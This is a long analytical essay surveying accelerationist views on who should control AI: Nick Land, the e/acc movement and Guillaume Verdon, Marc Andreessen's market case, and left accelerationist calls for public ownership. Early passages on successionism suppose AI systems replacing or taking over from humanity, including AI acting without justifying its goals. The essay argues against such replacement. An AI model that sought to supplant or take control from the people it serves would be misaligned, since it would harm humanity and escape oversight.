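Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* accuses accelerationists of being far too optimistic. It argues that even when they predict extinction, they assume history has a goal that justifies everything leading up to it. Land can deny that he is justifying anything, since he calls the process nihilistic, but then he cannot also claim that people ought to get out of its way. More harshly, the philosopher Reza Negarestani argues in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) that Land's position protects itself against reasons.

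Land gives a reason to expect something better than mindless growth. He rejects the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If that thesis is right, a superintelligence might devote itself to making paperclips. Land believes that an intelligence driven first by what he calls the will-to-think, the drive to improve itself, will outcompete one that uses its intelligence only to serve some other goal.

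*Book Review Xenosystems*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a collection of Land's writing, accepts part of this. The reviewer agrees that intelligence cannot simply serve the values people already hold, because people must think those values through and modify them before they apply to the real world. The reviewer also rejects the thesis as Bostrom stated it, but thinks more technical versions still mostly apply to artificial general intelligence. Even if Land were right about competition, winning would not show that the winner's goals were worth having. A system with a fixed and worthless goal might also win if it gained power early and suppressed its rivals.

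### What would make a successor worthy?

If AI systems have no experiences, replacing humanity with them would leave animals as the only beings on Earth that feel joy or suffering, however much the machines achieved. Conscious systems might still be cruel. A successionist who cares about the result therefore needs AI successors to be conscious and have good values. Sutton predicts that the most intelligent will rule, but they might lack one or both of these traits.

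In *A Darkness unto Itself* (2026), Negarestani argues that a successor could also act, and even redesign itself, without being able to justify its commitments or to criticise and revise them in the light of reasons. He thinks that current AI is becoming better at acting without acquiring this kind of rational agency. If he is right, AI could take over from humanity without ever asking whether what it was doing was worthwhile.

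Page's charge of speciesism does not show that people should accept being replaced by AI. Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species, and the charge would be fair against someone who denied a conscious AI any moral standing because it was made of silicon. But a person can give AI full moral standing and still object to being replaced by it, just as people object when other humans try to kill them or take their country. Moravec's comparison of AI to children has the same weakness, because parents who hope their children will outlive them do not agree to die early to make room for them.

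Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in AI. A model trained on human writing can describe feelings convincingly whether or not it has any, so what it says about itself is weak evidence. Faggella's condition therefore can't be verified at present, and anyone who took it seriously would want to delay the handover until it could be.

### The people who already have control

Some people do control AI today, whether or not anyone should, but Land's theory tends to obscure their role. According to Epoch Magazine, he accepts that trade, finance and law are real but increasingly treats them as surface effects of a deeper acceleration. Yet individuals made recognisable choices to build today's systems. Lê recounts how technology figures sympathetic to e/acc backed Donald Trump in 2024 and how Trump, once in office, announced the Stargate data-centre project with OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and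 the investment company MGX. These organisations decide where to build, whom to supply and what to charge.

A follower of Nick Land could answer that the owners of AI companies have no real choice, since competitors would overtake any company that slowed down. This may be true of the pace of development, but it is much less convincing for other decisions, because companies under similar pressure already choose differently. Some publish their models' weights, while others keep them secret. They also differ in how they test their models and which military work they accept.

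If people give up on political control of AI, existing owners and officials keep the control they have, and fewer people ask them to justify how they use it. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) calls Land the sharpest thinker of accelerationism but looks for a moral outlook that does not abandon human agency. Successionists also face the question of ownership, because any successor would probably begin as a company's product, trained towards goals the company had chosen. A few people there might decide on everyone's behalf that it was a worthy successor.

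## Why do effective accelerationists and techno-optimists leave control to markets?

Effective accelerationists (e/acc) share Nick Land's view that capitalism is a kind of intelligence, but most of them expect it to benefit people. Marc Andreessen and other techno-optimists reach much the same policy through free-market economics. Both groups want competing firms, investors and customers to decide how AI develops. They think no central authority could know enough to do this well, and that anyone who had such power would abuse it.

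### How e/acc began

In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, in a post he later admitted was partly a joke. He and three other pseudonymous users set out the idea in a newsletter that month, after long conversations in Twitter's live audio rooms. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* says the founders thought fear of the future had captured the technology industry. They said they supported work on alignment but did not want fear to guide innovation.

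Beff Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. He explained it in July 2026 in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an episode of the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold. Verdon had felt watched at work, and chose a name that would make people think he worked for Amazon. He also made the character extreme, so his tweets are a poor guide to what he believes. Social media rewarded violent agreement and disagreement, so he took the position furthest from AI safety to pull opinion, and eventually policy, away from it.

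Forbes identified him on 1 December 2023, with the help of forensic experts who matched recordings of the two men's voices. In *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, the podcaster Lex Fridman called the article doxxing, or exposing someone's identity without consent. By then Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the startup investor Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their online profiles. Supporters had little else in common, and in an informal Twitter poll they split about evenly between left and right.

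### From physics to free markets

Verdon and another founder, Bayeslord, wrote the movement's main philosophical text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, in July 2022. It starts with dissipative adaptation, an idea proposed by the physicist Jeremy England, that matter driven by an outside energy source can rearrange itself in ways that absorb and release that energy better. Verdon and Bayeslord infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, or disorder. They argue that life copies itself because more organisms use up more energy, and that intelligence evolved because it helps organisms find resources.

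The word "exponentially" comes from a result in statistical physics. If a process releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, it is e^(Q/kT) times as likely to run forwards as backwards, where k is a constant. When Q is ten times kT, the ratio is about 22,000. This is why wood burns to ash but ash does not turn back into wood. But the formula compares a process only with its own reversal, so it does not show that a high-energy civilisation is more likely than a low-energy one. A forest fire also turns free energy into entropy quickly, without any intelligence.

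Verdon and Bayeslord call firms and states "meta-organisms", which compete for resources. They say that under capitalism, resources go to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. They conclude that capitalism is a form of intelligence that keeps finding energy and uses it to make civilisation grow.

They give several reasons why top-down control would work worse than markets. Officials rely on simple models of what a new rule will do, but economies are chaotic, so small changes can have large, unforeseen effects. Officials also see only part of what is happening, and information gets worse as it moves up a hierarchy. Even a state that could see everything would still have to simplify it until humans could understand it. Finally, anyone who corrupts the top of a hierarchy controls everything below.

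These are good reasons not to run an economy centrally. Like Berger's argument about planners, they are much weaker against a narrow rule, such as a ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons. The same reasons also apply to a large AI company, whose chief executive works from summaries and might be corrupt. Verdon and Bayeslord accept hierarchies that adapt and rely on competition to remove those that don't, so their case depends on competition lasting.

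They move from description to prescription when they write that one goal of e/acc is to help this adaptive process accelerate. They later say they want to follow the "will of the universe". The universe has no will, and like Land and Sutton, they would still have to show that the likely outcome is good. One reader commented with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her dead body would feed other living things.

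The *Notes* also change what counts as success. Early on, successful matter turns free energy into entropy, but near the end a successful civilisation turns it into "utility". Utility is by definition worth having, although few people want more entropy. To connect the two, Verdon and Bayeslord need a separate premise that a larger and more intelligent civilisation is better. Many people would accept this because such a civilisation could have better medicine and more knowledge, but accepting it for those reasons would also give them reason to oppose growth that made people's lives worse.

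E/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biological life. Verdon and Bayeslord contrast themselves with transhumanists, who want to enhance human beings, and say intelligence will have to move to other materials to spread to the stars. They dismiss the worry that unconscious machines might replace people because they expect conscious minds to outcompete such machines, but they give no evidence that consciousness is a competitive advantage. If markets came to favour machines over people, their principles would give them no reason to object.

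### What selection does

Verdon and Bayeslord support their preference for markets with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. According to the theorem, natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, or how much its members differ in fitness. They infer that a society should keep as much variety as it can. In their view, central planners tend to suppress variety because a uniform society is easier to control, and this makes the society less able to adapt.

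Suppose a population contains equal numbers of two types. Members of the first type leave an average of 1.0 copies of themselves per generation, and members of the second leave 1.2. Average fitness is 1.100 and the variance is 0.01. In the next generation, the fitter type makes up 54.5% of the population (0.5 × 1.2 / 1.1), so average fitness rises to 1.109. The increase of about 0.009 equals the variance divided by the average, as the theorem predicts for this simple case.

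| Generation | Share of the fitter type | Average fitness | Variance in fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.100 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 54.5% | 1.109 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 86.1% | 1.172 | 0.0048 |
| 20 | 97.5% | 1.195 | 0.0010 |

Selection uses up the variety it depends on, so by generation 20 nearly all of the population is of one type and it has almost stopped improving. The same calculation applies to two AI companies that start with equal revenue. If one grows by 20% a year and the other does not grow, the first has 86% of their combined revenue after ten years.

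New entrants can stop the fitter type from taking over completely. If newcomers, split equally between the two types, replaced a tenth of the population each generation, the fitter type would level off at about 77%. Fisher's theorem therefore does not show that free competition keeps power spread out, because that depends on how easily newcomers can enter and survive.

Fitness here means only the number of copies a type leaves. A firm can grow by making better products, but also by buying its rivals or leaving other people to bear the harm it causes. Selection favours all of these equally, so fitness can rise without making anyone better off.

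On the podcast, Hsu suggested that people worried about AI might welcome variety as long as the risk of a disaster for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied that nobody can make that trade, since the most valuable inventions are also rare and unpredictable. But societies do make it when they regulate drugs. Regulators let companies try thousands of compounds but stop them from selling the ones that prove too dangerous in trials. Some good drugs arrive late or never as a result, but pharmaceutical innovation continues. Selection also works only on populations that survive, so an experiment that killed everyone would leave no one to adapt.

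### Andreessen's case for the market

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, argues mainly from economics. He calls the market "a discovery machine" and relies on the knowledge problem described by the economist Friedrich Hayek. Knowledge of what people need and could supply is scattered among millions of individuals. In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why. A planner would first have to collect all that knowledge, and much of it would be out of date by the time it arrived.

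Prices leave out harm to people who are neither buying nor selling. If a company's model makes cyberattacks cheaper, the model's price will not cover the victims' losses unless the law makes the company pay. Hayek saw this kind of problem, and wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that bans on certain poisonous substances and limits on working hours were fully compatible with competition. Someone can therefore accept the knowledge problem and still support general safety rules. Andreessen, however, says that a demoralisation campaign against technology has used names such as "trust and safety" and "risk management".

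His answer to concentrated ownership is a single sentence, "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels." The usual reasoning is that high profits attract competitors, who undercut the monopolist, while members of a cartel are tempted to cheat each other. This works well where starting a rival firm is cheap, but badly where a newcomer must first spend billions, existing firms have tied up scarce supplies, or customers cannot easily switch. Adam Smith, one of the manifesto's "patron saints", warned that people in the same trade seldom meet without conspiring to raise prices.

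Andreessen has a stronger argument when he warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Suppose an AI licence costs $5 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork. A company with revenue of $50 billion could easily pay that, but a startup with revenue of $5 million would have to close. A badly designed safety law can therefore protect the largest developers. Legislators can reduce this problem by applying the most expensive duties only to large developers, so the risk of capture is more a reason to write rules carefully than a reason to have none.

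The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, calls the manifesto a creed for a religion of progress and counts 113 uses of "we believe". The manifesto's passage on monopoly fits this description, because Andreessen gives no evidence for it. An essay in his defence, *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, replies that critics attack a caricature, and that he hopes only for "the best fallen humanity can do", not for a perfect world. However, he could have modest hopes and still be wrong about monopolies.

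### Whom do the machines serve?

Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and lists him as a patron saint, but rejects Land's view that humans are the machine's temporary host. He writes, "The techno-capital machine works for us", and insists that people will always be the masters of technology. He differs too from Verdon and Bayeslord, who come first on his list. They are content for intelligence to stop being biological, while he wants 50 billion or more people living on Earth and other planets.

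He does not say who "us" is. An automated weapon that does what its owner wants is completely obedient, but its obedience does not protect the people it is aimed at.

In a market, ordinary people have a say mainly as customers, workers and investors. They can stop buying from a company, leave it or sell its shares, but their influence depends on how much money or how many useful skills they have. According to Fortune (2023), Verdon defended this by saying he was "for billionaires" because great wealth was "kind of proof-of-stake voting". In a proof-of-stake cryptocurrency, people who lock up more coins get to confirm more of the transactions, so influence is roughly proportional to wealth. The comparison is apt, but such a system is close to the opposite of equal voting. It also gives extra influence to people whose wealth comes from inheritance, luck or a monopoly.

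AI could make this worse by reducing people's income from work. Andreessen says comparative advantage guarantees high employment whatever the level of technology. Under this principle, from the economist David Ricardo, even someone who is best at everything gains by concentrating on what they do best and buying the rest from others. People would therefore still have something to sell, but they might not earn enough to live on. If an AI system can do an hour of someone's work for $1, no employer will pay that person much more. Andreessen also rejects a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into animals farmed by the state. People without wages, savings or state support would have almost no market votes.

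### What Nordhaus measured

Andreessen says the Yale economist William Nordhaus has shown that creators of technology capture about 2% of the value it creates. The other 98% goes to society, so Andreessen calls innovation philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio".

He reports the number correctly. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) gives it as 2.2% of the total surplus, which is roughly the value of innovation to society beyond the cost of producing it. Nordhaus measured what he called Schumpeterian profits, the extra profits firms make because they innovate. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* explains that his estimate depends on how fast innovation raises productivity, what share of the gain an innovator captures in the first year, and how quickly the extra profit disappears as patents expire and competitors copy or improve the product.

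Inventors can end up with very little of an invention's value if their share starts small and shrinks every year. Suppose an invention is worth $100 million a year to society. The inventor keeps $7 million in the first year, and that amount falls by a fifth each year. After 20 years, the inventor has collected about $35 million, or 1.7% of the $2 billion total.

*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) covers American business from 1948 to 2001, so its data end long before modern AI. It estimates averages for the economy and its major industries, which can hide a few firms that captured far more. A frontier developer might keep a share above 2% if competitors found its models hard to copy, or below 2% if they copied them within months.

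Nordhaus blamed the 1990s bubble in technology shares on the alchemist fallacy, the mistake of forgetting that gold becomes cheap once anyone can make it. Investors in AI companies face the same problem. If a company made $50 billion a year from innovation and this was 2% of the value created, that value would total $2.5 trillion a year. People who pay high prices for AI shares must therefore expect either that society will benefit enormously or that companies will keep much more than 2% of the value they create.

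Even if AI companies keep only 2% of the surplus, they may still have a great deal of control. Their share measures how much they gain from the technology, whereas control includes deciding who may use it and on what terms. A water company may charge far less than its customers would be willing to pay, leaving them nearly all the surplus, but it can still cut them off. A large surplus can even increase a supplier's power, because customers who gain more from a service lose more if they are refused it. Competition from other suppliers would limit that power, but the 2% figure does not measure competition.

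### Verdon's later views

Although Verdon defends billionaires, he was very worried about concentrated power in the 2026 interview. He called a large gap in AI capabilities the greatest danger, because a company or country far ahead of the others could predict and dominate them. He also feared that governments would merge with AI companies and that each country would end up with a single, extremely powerful AI, which could lead to major wars.

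His remedy is to spread the technology. He recommends open-source AI and wants people to own a personal AI that learns from them. He wants the American right to free speech to cover what AI systems write, and a right to own compute modelled on the right to bear arms. He said that not everyone needs a supercomputer in the basement, but that the gap in computing power should be smaller. He also wants Elon Musk, whom he admires, to have strong competitors.

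He used to favour pure decentralisation, but now thinks some balance is necessary. He argues that because little information reaches the top of a society, few instructions should come back down. His model is the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which he describes as making one choice and leaving the rest to companies. It is an awkward model for him, because it also supervises banks in considerable detail. He might eventually accept some AI regulation, but he thinks no current proposal has the right scope and that having no regulation is best for now.

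Verdon's fear of capability gaps is in tension with his use of Fisher's theorem. If the fastest-growing developer takes an ever larger share, competition will produce the gap he fears, unless others can keep copying the leader or entering the market. Open models make copying easier, but the leading companies can refuse to publish theirs, and Verdon proposes no way to make them publish. In April 2026, he debated the risks of concentrated power with Vitalik Buterin in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Buterin has a more detailed plan for spreading power.

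His support for speed may also no longer be unconditional. He said he would rather die than live under a world government that used a single AI to manipulate everyone. If fast development by private firms led to something similar, he would have to prefer slower development to be consistent. But he blames this danger almost entirely on people who want to restrict AI, so he never has to choose between speed and avoiding that outcome.

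### Do these beliefs serve investors?

Andreessen and Verdon both have money at stake and would probably gain from faster development and fewer rules. Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI and spends heavily on politics. Below the manifesto on its website, the firm notes that it is an investment adviser and links to a list of its investments. Verdon's company, Extropic, is developing energy-efficient chips for AI, and in the interview he admitted he was biased about that kind of hardware.

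In *Effective obfuscation*, the developer and writer Ben Werdmuller (2023) summarises the technology critic Molly White's view that e/acc and effective altruism disguise selfishness as philosophy. White also objects that both assume very powerful AI is close, which leaves little room to discuss the people existing systems harm. Andreessen calls techno-optimism a material philosophy, not a political one. David Meyer (2023) disagrees in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and the manifesto seems clearly political, since it names statism and socialism as enemies.

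Self-interest does not make an argument false, so Hayek's point about prices is no weaker when an investor repeats it. Established AI companies may also profit from strict rules that keep out newcomers, so an appeal to safety can be as self-interested as an appeal to freedom. Venture capitalists often invest in small firms trying to displace large ones, which gives them a reason to oppose some monopolies.

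However, investors' incentives do help explain why they like variance so much. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 startups. If 99 fail and one returns $300 million, the fund has tripled its money. If one of the failures also did $1 billion of damage to strangers, the fund would normally still lose only the $1 million it had invested. Investors can therefore welcome extreme outcomes, because they share in the best ones and bear little of the worst. The public's losses have no such limit, and it cannot spread its risks across many civilisations as a fund spreads them across startups.

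Investors also want their successful companies to stay dominant. A fund may favour open competition when it backs a startup, then lose interest in competition once that startup controls a market. Support for rules that lowered the value of its largest holdings would be a clearer sign that the fund was acting on principle.

### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, place the whole debate in an older tradition. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements broadly hope to transform humanity through technology, reason more rigorously, or protect the very long-term future. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the movements share members, funders and ideas, some of which came from twentieth-century eugenics. They think this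 tradition drives the race to build AGI, while its supporters neglect the harm AI already does. Torres regards e/acc as an extension of the same tradition.

Some evidence suggests a shared background. Language Log's *Effective X* (2023) quotes Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, as saying that effective altruists and e/acc are "mostly the same people" and differ only over whether human extinction would be a problem. The name Extropic recalls extropianism, a techno-optimist movement of the late twentieth century.

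Critics of the TESCREAL label can reply that Shear's exception is very large, because people who want to slow AI to prevent extinction and people who oppose slowing it want opposite laws, even though they may read the same books. Groups with shared intellectual origins can hold different beliefs, and an idea may be correct despite discreditable origins. The label also fits e/acc's founders much better than the many supporters who just want fewer regulations and more startups.

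The charge about eugenics has some basis in Verdon's remarks. He told Hsu, who co-founded a company that screens embryos for genetic traits, that he was a big fan of such work. He compared it to how companies optimise crops and suggested using AI to guide human genetics towards higher intelligence. He also said that people who retreat from technology are removing themselves from the gene pool. Verdon did not propose coercion, and screening chosen by parents is very different from the forced sterilisation that many eugenicists supported. But he describes people in terms of evolutionary fitness, which is close to the thinking Gebru and Torres criticise.

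Verdon thinks Anthropic is trying to build a single dominant AI because of its staff's ideology, "even though that's not what the market wants". Gebru and Torres also blame ideology for the pursuit of AGI, and would prefer systems designed for defined tasks, which engineers can test properly. If they are right, a few people with unusual beliefs have directed billions of dollars of investment towards their own goals, which would count against Verdon's claim that markets reveal what people want and supply it.

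## Why do left accelerationists make public ownership the condition?

Left accelerationists want machines to take over as much work as possible. Like Andreessen, they think technology could make everyone richer, but they do not trust markets to share the gains. They argue that as long as machines are privately owned, automation will mostly bring profit to the owners and insecurity to everyone else. So they want some form of collective ownership, although they have usually described the benefits of automation in more detail than the institutions that would own the machines.

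### Marx on machinery

The argument goes back to notes that Karl Marx made in 1857 and 1858 and never published, including a passage now called *The Fragment on Machines*. A craftsman guides a hand tool with his own skill, but in an automatic factory, Marx writes, the machine has the skill and the worker merely watches over it. Machines reduce the labour that each product requires, but he argues that employers buy them so that workers spend more of the day producing profit, not to shorten the working day.

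Suppose workers need six hours to produce what they consume but work twelve, so their employer gets the product of the other six. A new machine doubles their output per hour. They can now produce what they consume in three hours, and if the day stays at twelve, the employer gets the product of nine. If the workers owned the machine, they could produce as much as before in six hours and take the rest of the day off. Marx quotes an 1821 pamphlet whose author called a nation truly wealthy when its people worked six hours a day instead of twelve.

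Marx writes that machinery "does not lose its use value as soon as it ceases to be capital", so a loom would still weave cloth if its owners changed. He concludes that workers must take over their own surplus labour, the hours they work beyond what their upkeep requires, and that free time would then grow for everybody.

Scholars disagree about how far these notes represent Marx's mature views. *Marx against Marx* criticises their narrow focus on machinery and argues that they do not fit the rest of his thought. Heinrich, in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, calls them a misconception that Marx overcame in *Capital*. The arithmetic of the working day holds either way, but it depends on employers still needing workers. If machines did everything, workers would have no labour to withhold and would need another way to gain control.

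Marx had given a different reason for speed in *On the Question of Free Trade*, a speech he made in Brussels in January 1848. He said workers did best when capital was growing, but would lose even then. Manchester had 1,088 cotton spinners in 1829 and 448 in 1841, although those 448 tended 53,353 more spindles than the 1,088 had. Growth also ruined small manufacturers and concentrated capital in fewer hands. Marx supported free trade anyway, because he thought it would sharpen the conflict between workers and owners and so hasten a revolution.

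In 1848, Marx wanted to speed up a system that he expected to hurt workers, so that they would overthrow it. In the *Fragment* he considers the machines themselves worth keeping, and most left accelerationists have adopted this idea. The 1848 strategy has a poor record. Britain repealed its tariffs on grain in 1846, but in an 1888 text, available on the Marxists Internet Archive, Friedrich Engels was still arguing that free trade would create the conditions for revolution soonest. Meanwhile, workers had won shorter hours, though the mills stayed in private hands. Marx describes how landlords, angry with the manufacturers over the repeal, helped workers win the Ten Hours' Bill, which they had demanded for 30 years.

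### Repurposing what capitalism built

Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek turned the argument of the *Fragment* into a political programme in their *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013). They want to redirect the existing infrastructure of production, finance and logistics "towards common ends" rather than smash it. They accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration, since capitalism moves fast but only in profitable directions. They cite patent wars and slightly better gadgets as results. A drug company might similarly spend more on a new version of a profitable pill than on a disease that mainly affects poor people.

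Williams and Srnicek consider technology necessary but never sufficient for a better society. They criticise techno-utopians for expecting it to end social conflict automatically, and want the left to use it to win such conflicts. That would require planning, supported by economic models and large amounts of data. They admire Project Cybersyn, an attempt by Chile's socialist government in the early 1970s to manage state-owned industry through a computer network. They admit that Cybersyn and similar Soviet experiments failed, but blame the political and technological limits of the time. A military coup ended Cybersyn in 1973, so it provides little evidence about whether such planning can work.

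The manifesto is much vaguer about who would control the planners. Williams and Srnicek want a central authority under collective control, combined with looser networks. They define democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", rather than by voting or assemblies, so leaders could claim to be pursuing that goal while refusing to let anyone vote them out. They also say that secrecy and exclusion sometimes have a place in effective politics.

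They dropped the word "accelerationism" in their book *Inventing the Future* (2015). Srnicek explained that it had become too popular and that "we don't just want everything to go faster, anyway". The Pensive Quill's *Technological utopias nuts and bolts* (2016), a critical review, lists the book's four demands:

1. full automation
2. a shorter working week
3. a basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work
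4. a weaker work ethic.

Srnicek's slides for his 2017 talk *Towards a Post-Work World* list a three-day weekend as the second demand and an ethic of play as the fourth.

The demands support one another. Suppose 100 employees each work 40 hours a week, and new software takes over a fifth of their work. The firm could dismiss 20 of them, or it could put everyone on a 32-hour week with a three-day weekend. A basic income would support people who lost their jobs anyway, and a weaker work ethic would make others less likely to despise them. The shorter week and the basic income could also speed up automation, because employers would have to pay more to fill unpleasant jobs and so would have more reason to buy machines.

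In *Demanding a Post-Work World*, Danaher (2015) explains that Williams and Srnicek want the labour movement to embrace automation, and even technological unemployment, as a way out of drudgery. They do not expect automation to provide that way out by itself. In a passage reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *Postcapitalism and a World Without Work*, they predict that more automation will bring insecure work, recoveries without new jobs and growing slums.

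None of the four demands specifies who should own the machines. A government could tax private AI companies to pay for a basic income and leave their owners in charge. People would then have money but no say over which systems the companies built, and the companies could lobby to reduce the payments. Williams and Srnicek need collective ownership more for their larger aim of an economy beyond capitalism than for any single demand.

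Ownership does not guarantee free time either. In *After Work* (2023), Helen Hester and Srnicek examine housework, which families usually do with machines they own. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners made each task easier, but standards of cleanliness rose, so people spent much of the time saved on more cleaning. Workers who owned an AI system might likewise use it to produce more instead of working less, especially if they had to compete with other firms.

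### Abundance and planning

The British journalist Aaron Bastani gave this tradition its best-known slogan in his 2019 book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*. He expects technology to make energy, goods and services so cheap that scarcity largely disappears, unless companies use patents and monopolies to keep prices high. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes his 2015 call for a working week of 10 or 12 hours and for guaranteed housing, education and healthcare. In the book he prefers free public services to a cash basic income. AI does not yet fit his prediction of abundance very well, because every use of a model takes chips and electricity, and somebody has to decide who gets them.

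People who own or run AI companies like similar visions. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, note that Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, all admire Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Banks was a socialist who imagined a society without money or compulsory work, governed by superintelligent machines called Minds. Boucher and McAvan warn that such a vision can make questions of power seem unimportant. The vision is also a problem for socialists, because legally owning a system that nobody can steer would give the public very little control.

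Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski defend planning more directly in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019). Hayek argued that no planner could gather the knowledge that prices convey. Phillips and Rozworski reply that Walmart and Amazon already plan on an enormous scale, since their warehouses and departments follow instructions instead of trading with one another. They want to bring this kind of planning under democratic control.

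The example shows that very large organisations can plan, but Walmart also relies on markets. It compares suppliers' prices, and it finds out quickly when customers prefer another shop. A single planner for the whole economy would lose much of this information. A public AI laboratory would avoid this problem because it could buy chips and electricity at market prices and plan only its own research, as private laboratories do.

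### What collective ownership of AI could mean

In *Collective ownership of AI*, the political theorist Markus Furendal (2024) separates two kinds of reason for changing who owns AI. The first is that private ownership may be unjust because companies train their models on what other people have written, drawn and recorded. A licence could pay an artist whose pictures a company used, but it would do little for ordinary users, because one person's data are worth almost nothing on their own. People who sell theirs through specialised companies mostly earn between $5 and $15 a month. Furendal therefore treats the data as a commons, a resource that belongs to everyone, and compares AI companies to landowners who fenced off common land.

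Critics object that copying a text, unlike fencing a field, leaves it available to others. Furendal answers that companies had a unique chance to collect human writing cheaply, before AI-generated text began to fill the internet. He acknowledges that, even so, the public could receive its share through taxes or a basic income. His other argument from justice is that automation threatens the welfare state by reducing wage income, which governments tax heavily. A publicly owned fund could replace some of that revenue. He thinks voters might also accept its payments more readily, since people would be receiving income from something they own rather than someone else's money.

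Taxes do less to answer the arguments from democracy. A few executives decide what kind of AI everyone else will live with, and voters can only react afterwards. Rich companies can also lobby against laws or threaten to move abroad. Furendal thinks the case for collective ownership is most compelling when companies become powerful enough to undermine democratic institutions in this way. But a government too weak to tax or regulate these companies would probably also be too weak to take them over. His argument is therefore strongest as a reason to act before companies become that powerful.

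Collective ownership can take several forms, and each would put different people in charge.

| Form | Who would decide | Who or what stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Public research programme | Elected governments set the goals and budget, and scientists run the work | Private companies and their products |
| Public compute | A public agency chooses which projects get computing time | What companies do with their own data centres |
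| Public option (a state-provided AI service at a fixed price) | A public agency sets the price and quality | Companies' competing services |
| Sovereign or citizens' fund | Fund managers vote the public's shares | Daily decisions, and all major decisions if the fund holds too few votes |
| Worker cooperative | The company's employees | Users, and people whose jobs its products replace |
| Nationalisation | The government, or managers it appoints | People in other countries |

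Publicly funded research and democratic companies solve different problems. A government that funds research can direct it and publish the results, but private companies may then turn those results into products and keep the profits. Furendal suggests offering prizes for particular inventions, so that developers recover their costs and everyone can use the models. In a democratically run company, the members control the products and profits. But if the members are all AI engineers, they may care no more than shareholders do about the people their software puts out of work.

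Cost is the main obstacle to a public laboratory. Furendal cites estimates that Google spent around $900 to train the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and around $190 million to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. He points to the Apollo programme as evidence that governments can raise large sums when they want to. A public computing cluster is a cheaper start. In 2025, California passed a law to plan one, called CalCompute, to give researchers and others an alternative to renting from large companies. Such a cluster would widen access but give the public no say over the companies' own models.

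A citizens' fund could acquire ownership gradually. If a law made an AI company issue the fund new shares equal to 5% of the company's existing shares every year, the fund would own 39% after ten years and a majority after 15. At 2% a year, a majority would take 36 years. Even with a majority, the fund might not have control, because founders sometimes hold special shares with extra votes. Furendal gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who is Meta's controlling shareholder, chair and chief executive.

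### Can the public reuse what companies built?

Marx's loom would weave the same cloth for any owner, but software is often built around its owner's aims. For example, a warehouse system that times workers' every movement is useful mainly to someone who wants to make them work harder. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff argue that companies are developing AI to make capital less dependent on people. They doubt that a left-wing movement could simply take over this AI and use it for liberation.

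This objection is stronger for some parts of the system than for others. A data centre can run a model for hospitals as easily as one for advertisers, but products built to monitor people or hold their attention might not be worth keeping. A general-purpose language model falls in between, since a new owner could train it further but would inherit whatever the original developer had put into it. Much of the hardware and some of the models would therefore still be useful after a change of ownership.

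Aaron Benanav, a critic of automation theories, begins with a world in which everyone has healthcare, education and dignity, then asks what technical changes it would need. This reverses the approach of assuming a fully automated economy and imagining a better life within it. Such a society might want AI for medical research but have little use for automated advertising.

### Speed first, ownership later?

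According to *Critique of Accelerationism*, the Italian philosopher Franco Berardi objects that acceleration in itself only makes capital more powerful. If he is right, left accelerationists may defeat their own purpose by supporting rapid automation before ownership has changed. By the time the public tried to take over, workers would have lost the power to strike, and owners would have had years to turn their profits into political influence.

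Sweden's experience suggests that owners will resist even gradual change. In the 1970s the trade-union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that companies transfer part of their profits, as shares, to worker-controlled funds. Swedish unions were among the strongest in the world at the time, but employers fiercely opposed the plan, and a Social Democratic government introduced only a much weaker version in the 1980s. The next centre-right government abolished it in the early 1990s.

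A left accelerationist could answer that mass unemployment would produce a majority for public ownership. This is close to Marx's hope in 1848 and just as uncertain, because people who lose their jobs may blame immigrants or foreign competitors instead. A Marxist review in International Socialism argues that *Inventing the Future* ultimately reflects pessimism about winning most people over to anti-capitalism. Anyone that pessimistic has little reason to expect owners to lose a later vote on public ownership.

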